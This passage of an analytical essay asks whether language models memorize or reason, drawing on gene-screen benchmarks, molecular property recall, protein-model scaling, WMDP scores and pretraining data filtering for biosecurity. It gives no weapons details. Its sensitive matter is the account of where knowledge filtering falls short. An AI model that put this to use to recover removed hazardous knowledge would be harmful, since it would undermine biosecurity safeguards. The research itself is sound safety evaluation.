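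De Brouwer and colleagues turned published screens into 1,920 ranking tasks. In each task, the model reads a description of the screen and lists 100 genes, with the likeliest hits first. The average screen tested 13,826 genes. A list earns

DCG = Σ xᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where xᵢ is the relevance of the gene in position i. Relevance is close to 1 for the strongest hits, 0 for genes that aren't hits, and negative for genes with the opposite effect. A hit in first place counts in full, and one in 100th place counts for 0.15 of its relevance. Dividing by what a perfect list would earn gives a fraction n, and a correction for luck gives the final score:

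score = (n − n_random) / (1 − n_random)

A random list scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. If a list earns 20% of the perfect total and a random list would earn 5%, the score is 0.15/0.95, or 0.16. Gemini 3 Pro, the best single model, scored 0.157 on the main test set, which has 334 tasks from screens published after 2021. When De Brouwer and colleagues used the top genes from one run of an experiment to predict the results of a repeat run, the score was nearly twice Gemini's but still well below 1.

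In the Qwen3.5 family, scores generally rose with model size. The 2-billion-parameter model scored only 0.028, and gains leveled off among the three largest models, which have 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters. De Brouwer and colleagues suggest that these mixture-of-experts models' smaller active parameter counts may explain the plateau. If so, that would be evidence against pure memorization, because total parameter count, the better guide to how many facts a model can hold, grew 11-fold across the three. But total and active counts didn't vary independently, so this explanation is a guess.

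### The argument from equal size

De Brouwer and colleagues also compared Qwen models of about 8 billion parameters, the largest size that every generation included. Newer generations generally did better. Their argument from this runs roughly as follows:

1. Models of about the same size improved at AssayBench from one generation to the next.
2. Rare facts don't compress, so models of the same size can hold about the same number of them.
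3. Skills do compress, so a newer model can have more skill at the same size.
4. The improvement may therefore come from a better understanding of biology, and not just from remembering more about particular screens.

They cite Li for the second and third premises, and Li's fixed-size trend for rare facts was indeed nearly flat. They are cautious about the conclusion and offer two alternative explanations. The benchmark's answers may fit within what such a model can memorize, or newer training data may cover the subject better.

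Equal model size doesn't rule out better recall, because even the oldest model in the comparison had enough capacity to store every answer. A ranked list of 100 genes out of 13,826 takes about 1,375 bits, so all 1,920 lists take 2.6 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can store 16 billion bits, about 6,000 times as much.

Li's flat trend doesn't rule this out either. It averages over obscure facts from many fields, so a model could learn much more about genetics while its recall of facts about small towns and computer scientists stayed the same.

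Suppose the probability that newer models outperform older ones of the same size is 0.9 if the newer models understand more biology, and 0.7 if their training data only covers more of it. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, so seeing the gain raises the probability that they understand more biology from 50% to 56%. The trend would be much stronger evidence if it also held on screens published after all the models had finished training.

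### A baseline that only counts hits

A simple method does almost as well as the leading models. It takes the screens published before 2021, counts how often each gene was a hit in screens of the same broad type, and always submits the most frequent hits. It ignores the drug and the cell type. De Brouwer and colleagues found that this gene-frequency baseline scored 0.133, behind Gemini 3 Pro (0.157) and GPT-5.4 (0.147) but ahead of GPT-OSS-120B (0.121). On a simpler measure, the share of top-ranked genes that were hits, it practically tied with Gemini at 22%, though more of its genes than Gemini's had the opposite of the requested effect.

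Much of the baseline's success comes from screens of cell survival and growth, where the same essential genes turn up again and again.

This makes the size curve harder to interpret. A model could raise its score from 0.028 to about 0.133 by learning five lists of 100 common hits, one for each broad type of screen in the benchmark. That is 500 gene names, or about 7,000 bits. Since GPT-OSS-120B scored below the baseline, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen models very likely did too, and their whole improvement could come from better knowledge of which genes are usually hits. Such a list carries over to new screens, so it counts as learned structure, but it is much simpler than the biological "world model" that De Brouwer and colleagues have in mind.

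The models' mistakes partly fit this explanation. All the models named too many disease-associated genes, probably because the training text discusses those genes often. GPT models also named too many cell-cycle genes, and Gemini models named too many genes from developmental biology.

### Screens newer than the training data

De Brouwer and colleagues also looked for signs that Gemini 3 Pro had memorized particular screens. Its scores varied with publication year, but citation counts largely explained this, and it did better on screens with more citations. We would expect memorization to produce this pattern, because the training text probably mentions highly cited results more often. But a screen may also be highly cited because it gave a clear result about a well-understood process, and a model that reasoned from general biology would do well on it too.

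A cleaner approach is to test models on results that came out after their training data. The researchers collected 19 screens from five papers published between September 2025 and April 2026. Scores on these compare with the main test set as follows:

| Method | Main test set | 19 newest screens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.157 | 0.111 | −29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.147 | 0.098 | −33% |
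| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.121 | 0.083 | −32% |
| Gene-frequency baseline | 0.133 | 0.089 | −33% |
| Small neural network trained on older screens | 0.057 | 0.066 | +17% |

De Brouwer and colleagues compare the language models with the small neural network, whose score didn't fall, and see a possible sign of memorization. But the baseline's score also fell, by a third, and it can't have memorized anything in either test set because it uses only screens from before 2021. The new screens are probably just harder for most methods. They also differ in kind, since 17 of the 19 measure molecular outputs such as the activity of a pathway, compared with 39 of the 334 in the main test set.

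Gemini 3 Pro led the baseline by 18% on the main test set and 25% on the new screens. If the lead had come from remembering published screens, it should have shrunk on the new ones. Nineteen screens from five papers are too few to show that the lead grew, but there is no sign that it collapsed.

A good prediction for a new screen shows that the model didn't recall the result, but it doesn't show how much the model worked out. For example, one of the five papers describes a screen for genes that regulate T cells. A model that has read hundreds of papers about T cells can list the well-known genes from memory. To predict the result, it needs both stored facts and some grasp of which ones matter for the screen, and a larger model is likely to have more of both.

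When fine-tuning raises a model's score, the cause of the gain is known and the model's size hasn't changed. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-120B on the benchmark's older screens raised its score by only 1% on the main test set, but by 32% on the newest screens, from 0.083 to 0.109. The extra training data didn't include the newest screens' results, so the model must have learned something more general, though possibly only which genes tend to be hits.

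### Counting the digits that match

Numerical answers allow a more direct check, because a model usually reproduces a memorized number exactly, which an estimate seldom does. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) applied this check in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* to nine models: the small, medium and large versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. They gave the models molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters (benzene is c1ccccc1), and asked for a property of each.

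Three of the datasets had been public since before 2018. They cover solubility in water, lipophilicity (how much a compound prefers an oily solvent to water) and atomization energy (the energy needed to break a molecule into separate atoms). The solubility prompt named the dataset and asked for the value recorded there, which gave the models a clear opportunity to recall it.

A test for recall can give false negatives and false positives, so Busch and colleagues added controls for both. The positive controls were 41 atomic weights and 45 boiling points from Wikipedia, which the models had almost certainly read. The negative control was a set of antiviral potency measurements from 2025, published after the models' training data ended.

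Suppose the recorded value is 3.47 and the model gets the first digit right. If it remembers the value, the next digit will nearly always be right as well. If it has only estimated that the value is about 3, the next digit will match roughly one time in ten. These are the results without any examples in the prompt, pooled over the nine models:

| Data | Median correlation | First three digits right | Second digit right, given the first | Third digit right, given the first two |
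|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weights | 1.00 | 96% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Boiling points | 0.88 | 42% | 81.7% | 83.8% |
| Antiviral potency (2025) | 0.37 | 0.13% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Solubility | 0.78 | 0.33% | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Lipophilicity | 0.39 | 0.33% | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| Atomization energy | 0.01 | 0.16% | 17.8% | 7.6% |

(The 17.8% is mostly an artifact of the energy data, in which some second digits are much more common than others.)

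Results on the old datasets resemble those on the dataset the models can't have seen. For solubility, 10.8% of answers with the right first digit also had the right second digit, compared with 10.2% expected by chance. If the models got the second digit of a recalled solubility right as often as they did for recalled boiling points, only about 1% of those answers came from exact recall. Yet the correlation of 0.78 means the models were quite good at telling soluble compounds from insoluble ones.

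Partial matches can't rule out approximate memory. If a model had stored only that a compound's value is "about 3", its answers would look just like estimates from the structure. Busch and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their test can't prove the datasets were absent from training. They suspect that memorization depends on how people publish the values. Boiling points appear as plain text on many independent pages, while benchmark values are mostly in separate data files.

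Their results for individual models also show how little a size trend would have helped:

| Family | Measure | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Boiling points right to three digits | 16% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Solubility correlation | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | Boiling points right to three digits | 7% | 50% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | Solubility correlation | 0.63 | −0.02 | 0.85 |
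| Gemini 2.5 | Boiling points right to three digits | 37% | 60% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Solubility correlation | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Recall of boiling points and estimation of solubility both tend to improve with model size, apart from the odd result for the medium GPT-5 model. The developers don't publish parameter counts for these models, so only the order of sizes is known. The digits, rather than the trends, distinguish recall from estimation here.

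The number of exact matches on solubility rose with model size in the GPT-4.1 family, from 6 to 12 to 17 out of 4,360 answers. This rise is weak evidence of memorization, because the two larger models also got the first digit right more often, which gave them more chances to match the other digits by luck. When the first digit was right, the second matched about 10% to 11% of the time at all three sizes.

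### Hiding the chemistry

Busch and colleagues then gave the models 1,000 solved examples and removed information in stages. They withheld the name of the property, flipped the values and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100, and replaced the characters of the SMILES notation with unfamiliar ones. With all these changes in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation fell only from 0.96 to 0.92 on solubility, but from 0.72 to 0.35 on lipophilicity.

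They suggest that performance which survives this treatment indicates robust reasoning, while a collapse indicates contamination or shallow heuristics. Their own baselines make this doubtful. A linear formula that only counts the characters in each string reached 0.89 on solubility with the same number of examples, so a model may need to do little more than count characters to perform well on the disguised strings. The same formula got only 0.40 on lipophilicity, and the digits there showed no sign of exact recall. More likely, Gemini had learned some chemistry that helps with lipophilicity but couldn't apply it once the molecules were unrecognizable.

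The researchers also disguised the boiling points, which the models had demonstrably memorized. With nothing hidden, 87% of answers with the right first digit also had the right second digit. Withholding the property's name lowered that share only to 83%, since most models could evidently tell from the examples that the numbers were boiling points. Rescaling the values lowered it to 52%, and rescaling them while also withholding the name lowered it to 27%. The share came close to chance only when the molecules were disguised as well.

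The overall figure was 52%, but it differed widely between models. In the GPT-4.1 family, it was 0% for the smallest model, 13% for the medium one and 50% for the largest. The rescaled numbers were new, so the largest model was apparently recalling the real boiling point and working out the conversion from the examples.

This is a problem for using perturbed questions to separate memorization from learned structure. Even if every answer starts from a memorized value, accuracy on altered items can rise with size because larger models are better at undoing the alteration. The earlier figure of 0.1 for the probability of a rise under memorization therefore applies only to changes that a model can't undo, such as new numbers in a word problem, where the old answer usually doesn't lead to the new one. It doesn't apply when a question asks for the answer on a different scale, because a model can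 convert the memorized value.

Busch and colleagues tested whether the same trick explained the solubility results. They replaced the rescaling with a wave-shaped function, so the new values had little overall correlation with the real ones (−0.19). GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still reached correlations of 0.63 to 0.75, compared with 0.49 for a standard method that averages the values of similar molecules. Remembered solubilities would have helped little here, so the models must have learned most of the relationship from the examples.

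### Protein models that get worse with size

In contrast, larger protein language models often do worse on one important task. Their tokens are amino acids, the units that make up a protein. ESM-2, a widely used family, has models from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. They are trained to fill in masked amino acids in natural sequences. Training uses about 65 million of these sequences, according to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*.

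Larger ESM-2 models are better at predicting how a protein folds. PyPI's *fair esm* page, which documents the software, gives scores for predicting which amino acids touch in the folded protein, and for predicting the whole structure on a set of test proteins from 2022:

| Parameters | Contacts | Whole structure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 15.9 | 48.1 |
| 35 million | 28.8 | 56.4 |
| 150 million | 42.2 | 64.9 |
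| 650 million (listed as 700 million) | 50.1 | 70.1 |
| 3 billion | 52.7 | 71.8 |

The curve rises throughout. Under version (a), this would be evidence that larger models have learned more about how proteins fold. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) found in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* that ESM-2 relies on statistics about short stretches of sequence that interact. A larger model could store these statistics for more kinds of protein, so part of the rise may come from storage, even though the statistics help with new proteins.

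Predicting the effects of mutations is different. Researchers usually compare the probability that the model gives the new amino acid with the probability it gives the original:

score = ln p(mutant) − ln p(original)

A score near zero suggests a harmless mutation, and a very negative score suggests a harmful one. *ProteinGym*, by Notin, Kollasch and colleagues, collects laboratory experiments for checking such scores. The experiments measure the effects of many mutations on a protein.

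*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 154 of these experiments, covering about 487,000 mutations. Larger ESM-2 models gave the natural sequences higher probabilities, as they are trained to do. But accuracy on mutations peaked at 650 million parameters, and the models with 3 billion and 15 billion did worse. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* reports a peak at the same size on 94 human proteins.

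Other model families show the same decline. Hou and colleagues note that the 3-billion-parameter xTrimoPGLM model beats the 10-billion and 100-billion versions, and that ProGen3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters beat those with 10 billion and 46 billion. *RITA* (2022) found that accuracy rose up to its largest model, but that model had only 1.2 billion parameters, so the series may have ended before any decline. Irregular curves also appear in tasks other than predicting the effects of mutations. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Lourie and colleagues in which only 39% of 46 tasks scaled predictably.

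### Why better sequence prediction can hurt

For example, about 20% of mutations in the human protein PTEN were harmful in laboratory experiments. Hou and colleagues found that the smallest ESM-2 model scored nearly all mutations as harmless, while the largest scored most of them as very harmful. The 150-million-parameter model did best. Its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth, compared with less than 0.3 for the smallest and largest models.

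The probabilities of the 20 amino acids at each position have to add up to 1, so as a model becomes surer of the original, every alternative looks worse. Here is an invented example with two positions in a protein, one where mutations do great harm and one where they hardly matter. The remaining probability is split equally among the other 19 amino acids:

| Model | Probability of original, sensitive position | Probability of original, tolerant position | Score, sensitive | Score, tolerant |
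|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6% | 5% | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 90% | 20% | −5.1 | −1.6 |
| Large | 99% | 98% | −7.5 | −6.8 |

The large model predicts the natural sequence best but hardly distinguishes the two positions. When its predictions for hundreds of positions are this similar, small errors are enough to put the positions in the wrong order.

Across all 154 experiments, accuracy was highest when the model gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 30%. Near that level, ESM-2 models of all sizes did about equally well. The 650-million-parameter model did best overall because it gave more proteins a probability near that level. Accuracy peaked at this intermediate probability only for predicting which positions are sensitive. Accuracy at predicting which substitutes a given position tolerates rose steadily with the probability of the original amino acid, although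 no model did this well.

Hou and colleagues think that a model's accuracy depends on how closely its probabilities follow the pattern of conservation in related proteins. An amino acid that hardly varies between species is probably important. Models trained on a single protein family follow this pattern directly, and they showed no such hump. A general model can assign a high probability for other reasons, including chance. When Hou and colleagues compared five models that differed only in the random choices made during training, one mouse protein had a typical probability of 33% in one model and 10% in another.

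Memorization is one of those possible reasons. If the largest ESM-2 model is nearly certain of almost every amino acid in PTEN, even at positions that tolerate mutations, it may well have memorized the sequence. Memorization would then lower accuracy as models grow, whereas it raised accuracy in the experiments with facts. But Hou and colleagues didn't measure memorization separately, and they found that having many relatives of a protein in the training data didn't explain the drop.

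Researchers have offered other explanations for why larger models do worse. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* suggests overfitting as the cause, since ESM-2's developers didn't give the larger models more data. Weinstein and colleagues argue that larger models estimate the distribution of natural sequences more accurately, and that this distribution differs from fitness. Hou and colleagues reply that ESM-2's probabilities for whole proteins barely correlate with conservation among related proteins, so better estimation can't be the full explanation.

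Viral proteins are an exception that matters for tests of hazardous biology. Gurev and colleagues found that larger models predict the effects of viral mutations better. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of viral proteins in the training data. They argue that this scarcity keeps the proteins' probabilities low, so a larger model raises them toward the range that gives the best predictions instead of past it.

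The decline also depends on how researchers extract the prediction. After fine-tuning on measured mutation effects, larger ProGen3 models tended to do better than smaller ones. The larger models evidently still held useful information about mutations that comparing two probabilities no longer revealed.

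## Tests of hazardous knowledge

Some tests cover biology and chemistry that developers would rather a model didn't know. A model that has memorized a hazardous fact is already a concern, but training the next model without the documents that contain it should help. If the model instead works out its answers from general science, removing documents won't help, and the model may also be able to answer questions that no document covers.

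### What WMDP measures

The best-known public test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues released in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) to measure hazardous knowledge and test ways to remove it. It has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

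Publishing questions about how to make a weapon would itself be dangerous, so WMDP covers knowledge between textbook science and weapons instructions. Its questions test knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it, or forms part of it.

Li and colleagues point out that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer these questions probably lacks the knowledge to help much with a weapon, but answering them doesn't show that a model can combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

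The proxy also assumes that a model with the middle-ground knowledge tends to have the dangerous knowledge too. This is plausible if the model learned both from the same specialist papers, but less plausible if it learned the answers to the proxy questions from ordinary textbooks.

### Scores within one model family

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on the biology questions:

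| Parameters | WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 51% |
| 1.5 billion | 67% |
| 7 billion | 75% |
| 32 billion | 81% |
| 72 billion | 84% |

From the smallest model to the largest, chemistry scores rose from 37% to 64% and cybersecurity scores from 34% to 63%.

The biology scores rise by about 15 points per tenfold increase in size, almost exactly the slope that Li found for obscure facts in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. But Li's slope came largely from how the questions were sorted, and some reasoning tests have slopes nearly as steep, so the match is not enough to conclude, using version (b) of the inference, that WMDP-Bio measures stored facts. The curve would look the same whether the larger Qwen models had stored more specialist facts, understood more general biology, or become better at multiple-choice tests.

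Strong models' scores on the biology questions also leave little room for improvement. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 86.3%, each with a margin of error of nearly 2 points. Two strong models can therefore differ a lot in biology knowledge and still get the same score.

The smallest models' scores are hard to interpret for a different reason: many of the questions can be answered correctly without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. The smallest Qwen model scored only 5 points higher.

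### Questions that models can answer without reading them

O'Brien and colleagues examined these shortcuts by giving three models the four answer choices without the question. Guessing would get 25%, but Llama 3.3 70B got 55%, Llama 4 Scout 51% and OLMo 2 32B 50%. Llama 3.3's training data ends before WMDP came out, so it can't have memorized the test.

From the answer choices alone, all three models got the same 405 questions right. If their successes had been independent, we would expect about 180, so the models were evidently using the same clues. O'Brien and colleagues removed these questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. By subtraction, the three models got only 27% to 34% of those right.

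They also made a cloze version of the test, which never shows the choices together, so the model can't compare them. The experimenters give the model the question and calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, adjusting for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. This version leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without the list of choices, such as those with "both A and C" as an option.

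Every model O'Brien and colleagues tested did worse on the stricter versions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 72% on the full test, 65% on the robust questions and 46% on the cloze questions. The format can also change how models compare. Gemma 3 4B scored 9 points higher than their own unfiltered model on the robust questions, but the two scored the same on the cloze questions.

### Twins with and without the documents

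The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* compares models of the same size trained on different text. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all of the text. For the others, they first filtered out documents that might teach knowledge related to biological threats. The filtered models made slightly more than one pass through the remaining text to reach the same number of tokens.

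The filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from specialist papers. Any document with at least two of these terms was suspect. The strong filter removed all suspect documents, about 8% of the total. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the last 50 billion tokens it used a second model to rescue the documents that looked harmless. These are the results on the multiple-choice questions:

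| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 answerable from the choices | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

Filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance on the robust questions and nearly all of it on the cloze questions, where the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models scored about chance. Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed.

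Surprisingly, the strong filter lowered scores by 24 points on the 405 questions in the second row, but by only 9 on the robust questions. Removing biology papers shouldn't matter if models could answer the 405 purely from clues such as length, so many of these "shortcut" questions must also depend on knowledge. A model that knows some virology can often spot the one true statement among four without seeing the question. Dropping these questions makes it harder to score well through shortcuts, but it also discards some evidence of what the model knows.

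O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored lower just because they had had less practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 practice questions, after removing any with the listed terms. Both models improved by about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at 10 points.

Another possibility is that a model still has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Some safety methods try to disrupt how a finished model processes dangerous topics. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models treated this way on ordinary Wikipedia text, their scores on the biology questions quickly recovered, although the text taught them nothing about the subject. The same training didn't change the filtered models' scores. This is what we would expect if the treated models still had the knowledge and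 the filtered models had never learned it.

### Why a twin is better evidence than a curve

A larger model has more capacity, memorizes after fewer exposures, and learns rarer rules. Any of these could raise its WMDP score. The twins have the same capacity and amount of training, so a large difference in their scores almost certainly comes from the documents.

The unfiltered model's correct cloze answers could depend on the removed documents or come from the rest of its training text. If they depend on the removed documents, the filtered model should fall to about chance, with a probability of perhaps 0.9. If they come from the rest, it should keep most of the score, and the probability of a fall to chance might be 0.1. A fall to chance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises even odds to a 90% probability that the answers depend on the removed documents. I wouldn't go much higher,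 because the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on this test, so a filtered model that kept a little of the knowledge would be hard to tell from one that lost it all.

Comparing twins also can't show whether a model recalls the removed documents or learned something more general from them. If a developer removed every page with a sum on it, the model would fail at addition, even though addition is a rule. Specialist papers likewise teach ways of reasoning about viruses as well as facts, and a filtered model loses both. Finding out which loss matters requires asking both twins questions whose answers aren't in the papers.

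In tests on labeled documents, the filter's list of terms caught 98% of the relevant ones, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Some of the drop in scores could therefore have come from removing ordinary biology from the training data. A third model, trained with an equal amount of unrelated biology removed, would show whether it did.

### Closed-book and open-book tests

O'Brien and colleagues then asked whether the filtered models could use the missing knowledge if someone supplied it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book test, the model gets only the question. In the open-book test, it also gets the abstract, which contains the answer.

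The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well on the open-book test. They lacked the facts but could still understand a technical passage. Removing documents from the training data therefore does little to stop a model that can search the web.

This open-book test is easy, though, because the people writing the questions were instructed to make them trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. Success shows that a model can find an answer in a passage, but not that it could combine several papers or notice that one of them is wrong. Those harder tasks might need background knowledge that the filter had removed.

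O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that a search tool makes a model much more dangerous, since a person could use the same tool without the model. Their reasoning holds only if people can make good use of what they find, and the studies below suggest that novices often can't.

### Filtering single tokens at several sizes

*Deep Ignorance* tested only one model size, so it doesn't show whether larger models would reconstruct the missing knowledge from related material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have too little knowledge of dangerous biology to measure, so the researchers used medicine as a harmless substitute and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

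The main idea is to filter tokens instead of whole documents. If a news article about a war has one paragraph about a disease, a document filter must keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can remove only the medical words and phrases. In one version of token filtering, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

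At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and about normally on subjects outside biology and medicine. When a judge model rated answers to ordinary health questions, the models trained with token filtering answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one of them wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

To compare sizes, Rathi and Radford converted each filtered model's loss on medical text into an amount of computation:

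1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their medical loss against the computation C used to train them, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a line, L = k/C^α.
2. Take a filtered model that used computation C_f, and measure its medical loss L_f.
3. Find the computation C_b at which the unfiltered line reaches the same loss, which is (k/L_f)^(1/α).
4. Divide C_f by C_b.

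With less than a 7,000th of the computation, an unfiltered model could match the medical loss of the largest model trained with medical tokens removed. For document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th.

All the models had the usual ratio of training tokens to parameters, so computation grows with the square of model size, and a factor of 7,000 in computation is a factor of 84 in size. The 1.8-billion-parameter model therefore predicted medical text about as well as a 22-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data would. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters.

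The smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the line beyond the model sizes used to fit it. The figure is also very sensitive to α. If α were 0.05, for instance, a loss 56% above the unfiltered model's would give a ratio of 7,000, and a loss 19% above it would give 30. Token filtering clearly worked better, but the 230-fold difference between the ratios doesn't mean it worked 230 times better.

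### What the widening gap suggests

The ratio rose with model size for both kinds of filtering. Medical loss still fell as the filtered models grew, but more slowly than it did without filtering. If the filtered models follow a line with a smaller exponent α_f, then

C_f/C_b ∝ C_f^(1 − α_f/α)

and the ratio keeps growing for as long as both lines hold.

The filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones in medicine as they grew, whereas we would expect them to catch up if larger models could work out medicine from biology and everyday text. This suggests that, at these sizes, most of what extra parameters add in medicine has to come from medical text. The filtered models still improved somewhat, either from related material or from medical tokens that the filter missed.

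Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, give a second set of twins. They were mainly testing a way to suppress knowledge during training, but they also trained filtered and unfiltered models at four sizes, again with medicine as the target. They measured the loss on the correct answers to exam questions. This is how much higher it was in the filtered models than in their unfiltered twins:

| Parameters | Medicine, documents removed | Medicine, tokens removed | Biology, documents removed |
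|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 |

With document filtering, the gap in medical loss between filtered and unfiltered models stayed about the same over a ninefold increase in size. With token filtering it grew, although the jump at the largest size came partly from a stricter filter (20% of tokens instead of 15%). The larger filtered models didn't recover the missing medical knowledge with either method. The constant gap under document filtering is consistent with Rathi and Radford's growing ratio, because the same absolute gap corresponds to more computation as the unfiltered loss falls. However, it makes the trend look less dramatic.

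Removing medical documents also raised the loss on biology questions, by about a third as much as on medical questions (last column). This matters to anyone who wants the model to keep its knowledge of the neighboring subject.

### Why the trend could reverse

Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might become less effective at larger scale. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter, or from documents it reads while answering. In that case, the benefit of filtering would grow with model size at first and then shrink.

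This warning is plausible because filtering makes facts rarer, and larger models can learn from fewer examples. Suppose a filter misses 2% of the relevant documents at random, the same share that the list of terms in *Deep Ignorance* missed in testing. A fact that appears in 5,000 documents would still appear in about 100, which could be plenty for a large model, while a fact that appears in 50 would remain in about one. So filtering should work best on knowledge that was already obscure, and larger models should need better filters to keep them from learning the same facts.

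Nobody has tested this on the largest models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists among its open questions whether larger models need more extensive filtering and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. The largest twins here have 6.9 billion parameters, while the largest public models have more than a trillion. I would not extrapolate a trend from models under 2 billion parameters to that size.

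### Are small models safe?

A related argument is that small models are safe, and only large ones need strict controls, because making a weapon takes a great deal of specialist knowledge and a small model has too few parameters to store much.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for rare facts, because how well a model recalls them depends strongly on its size. If a hazardous task requires thousands of details that each appear in only a few papers, a small general-purpose model will probably lack many of them.

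But the limit depends on what else the model has to learn, not only on its number of parameters. At 2 bits per parameter and a generous 50 bits per answer, fewer than 100,000 parameters could store the answers to all 3,668 WMDP questions. A developer can get a small model to store more specialist facts by changing the training text.

The scores depend heavily on training. OLMo 2 7B scored 67% on the full biology test, while the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, which is almost the same size, scored 53%. That gap is about as large as the gain from a tenfold increase in size among the Qwen models. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B also scored higher, at 61%. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to their own model's much shorter training.

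Small models also do well compared with people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives a human expert baseline of 60.5% on WMDP-Bio, and every model in its comparison beat it, including Qwen2.5-7B with 73.5%. In Dombrowski and colleagues' results, even the model with 1.5 billion parameters beat that baseline. This doesn't make it an expert, because a model can get many answers right without reading the questions. But models of this size score too high on WMDP-Bio for anyone to cite a low score as evidence that they are safe.

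The argument is even weaker for skills, because models of a given size have been gaining them quickly. If part of a hazardous task is planning an experiment or finding out why it failed, the model size needed for that part will probably keep falling. A size limit that was reasonable in one year could be too high two years later.

Stored knowledge hardly matters if the model can look documents up. The open-book results show that a model can use a passage it never learned. A small model with a search tool only has to be able to find the right document and understand it, which is much easier than remembering the literature.

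### What novices can do with a model's help

WMDP scores also don't account for the person using the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models help people with little experience of biology do computer-based tasks. Ten participants without a science background answered questions from several biology tests, sometimes with access to models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with access to models or with only the internet.

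Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts without models scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may be unfair to them.

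The control group could search the whole internet and still got very little right. This counts against the view that a model with a search tool adds little to what a person could find alone. But the models in this study had a great deal of stored knowledge, so we can't tell how much of the help came from that knowledge and how much from their explanations and corrections.

In one long design exercise, both groups received the key research paper at the start. The group with models scored 53% and the group without scored 58%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper removed much of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find it. If so, the models may have helped on other tasks mainly by supplying the right information. But the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section, so this result needs repeating.

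Models alone often beat novices who had a model's help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while the assisted novices scored 25%. The novices didn't always ask the right questions or trust the right answers. A model's knowledge score can therefore overstate how much it would help a beginner.

It can also overstate what a beginner will manage at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory. Models helped novices start protocols and get further through them, but not finish more of them within the time allowed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Much of laboratory work, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is hard to put into words, and a video may teach it better than text.

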